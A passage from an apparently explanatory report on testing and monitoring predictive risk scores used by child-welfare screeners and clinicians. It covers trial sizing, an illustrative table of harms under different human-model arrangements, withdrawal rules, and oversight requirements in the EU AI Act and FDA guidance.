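where m is the number of files per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results on the same reviewer's files. With 50 files each and a correlation of only 0.02, the 1,250 becomes about 2,500, which means 50 reviewers in each arm. Few offices have 150 screeners. If every screener works in all three arms, differences in general skill cancel out and the office needs fewer files. Differences in how much each person gains from advice do not cancel out, so a trial with very few reviewers says little about the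 next one the office hires.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the advice is safe. If accuracy is 75% in each of two arms of 1,250 files, the margin of error on the difference is 3.4 percentage points, so the advice could still be lowering accuracy by three points. The office should turn the display on only if the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the office has agreed to accept.

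### From test results to a choice

Suppose an office runs the trial with 2,500 files in each arm, a tenth of them about families new to the county. The table gives invented results per 1,000 files. A needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed child as 4. The last column gives the harm among the 100 files about new families.

| Arrangement | Missed children | Needless visits | Accuracy | Harm | Harm, new families |
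|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 190 | 75% | 430 | 38 |
| Advice | 50 | 160 | 79% | 360 | 58 |
| Separate judgement | 42 | 158 | 80% | 326 | 51 |
| Replacement | 80 | 120 | 80% | 440 | 85 |

Replacement is as accurate as separate judgement, but it causes the most harm of the four because more of its mistakes involve missing a child, so the office can rule it out. Advice reduces harm by 70 compared with the reviewer alone, more than the margin of error of about 53.

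But advice makes decisions about new families worse, because the model treats a missing record as a clean one. With only 250 such families in each arm, chance could barely explain this result. The office doesn't need to be certain, since it can identify these families from its own database and hide their scores. If reviewers judge new families without advice, total harm falls to 340 with advice for everyone else, or 313 with separate judgement.

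Separate judgement also takes more work. If the reviewer and the model disagree on 35% of the other 900 files, the office needs 315 extra readings to reduce harm by 27. That is worthwhile if a reading is less than about a twelfth as burdensome as a needless visit. The gap between the two arrangements is within the margin of error, so an office short of staff could reasonably choose advice. Either arrangement is a mixture that no arm of the trial tested, so the office should confirm the result on new files.

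The same table would support a different choice if the office considered a missed child and a needless visit equally bad. On the 900 settled families, the model alone would make 175 mistakes and separate judgement would make 179, so the office could let the model decide alone for those families, where the law allows it. If all three arrangements that use the model had caused more harm than the reviewer alone, even among settled families, the office should not use the model.

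### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once reviewers see the scores, the scores affect the data the office would use to check them. Wong and colleagues call this a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. An office can limit it by continuing to hide the score on a random 5% of files. Outcomes on those files show whether the scores are still calibrated, and comparing those outcomes with outcomes on the other files shows whether the advice still helps. The files without scores also give reviewers regular practice without the model.

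Some faults justify turning off the display the same day. One is a mismatch between live and recalculated inputs that moves scores across the cut-off. Another is using a new version of the model that has not passed the earlier checks, since its scores may mean something different.

Bias takes longer to establish. With 500 labelled files each quarter and a base rate of 34%, a significance test would detect a 5-point shift in a single quarter only about two-thirds of the time. Testing every quarter would also raise false alarms, as testing many groups does. A sensible rule is to investigate after one failed test and withdraw the scores if a second sample confirms that the bias exceeds the tolerance. If the bias affects only one group, the office may only need to withdraw that group's scores.

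Reviewers' behaviour can give an earlier warning than outcomes. A sudden rise in overrides for one kind of family is a reason to check the inputs, since reviewers may be reacting to a fault that nobody has found yet, as in Allegheny County. A steady fall in overrides towards zero may mean that people have stopped reading the files. The office could check this by repeating the test with false scores on closed files.

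The check should also count false alarms. At the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be false.

An office can withdraw a model only if it can work without it. The hospitals in that study felt unable to switch off their alerts even for a test, so an office should write down before release who will do what if the scores become unavailable.

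### Legal and reporting requirements

As of October 2026, the main European and American texts call for some of this evidence, but none of those below requires the full comparison of arrangements.

| Text | Status | Calibration | Evidence about reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but duties do not yet apply | Not required | Requires oversight measures, but no trial of decisions |
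| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but duties do not yet apply | Requires accuracy figures, without naming calibration | Not required |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Not binding | Not mentioned | Usability testing in some cases |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting guideline | Yes | Not its focus |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting guideline | Not its focus | Yes |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act. These include systems for law enforcement, employment and credit (National Law Review). They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

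Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 14*. *EU AI Act human oversight* says the article lists five abilities an overseer must have, starting with understanding what the system can and cannot do. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

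Article 14 also mentions automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act focuses on developers, it does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. Awareness may also not be enough, as the warnings in the photograph experiment showed.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. Developers must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The article does not specify calibration, so a developer might report only how well a model ranks cases. A buyer who wants to use the scores as probabilities would then have to ask for calibration results.

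In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists four conditions under which decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement without directing it. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

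The FDA expects automation bias to increase when people have no time to consider other information, so urgency affects whether it regulates software as a device. It counts sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Software that makes a long-term prediction from the same ordinary data can be exempt from the FDA's device requirements.

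For software not classed as a device, the FDA recommends describing the validation results in plain language, including any groups for which performance is untested or highly variable, and having the software flag missing or corrupted inputs. The FDA assumes that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation will judge it independently, but the heatmaps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did little to help them do so.

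On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which was one source of advice on testing, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The FDA's decision-support guidance, issued three weeks later, still refers readers to the international version of the withdrawn document.

Reporting guidelines come closer to the checks an office needs, although they do not set a standard that a model has to meet. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test prediction models. It lists calibration among the performance measures to report, along with results for important subgroups, and the 2026 sepsis study followed it. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early trials of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers who use it should describe the users and their training, how often those users followed the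 system's recommendations, and what errors occurred. It does not require a control group, so a study can comply without showing whether clinicians would have decided better alone.
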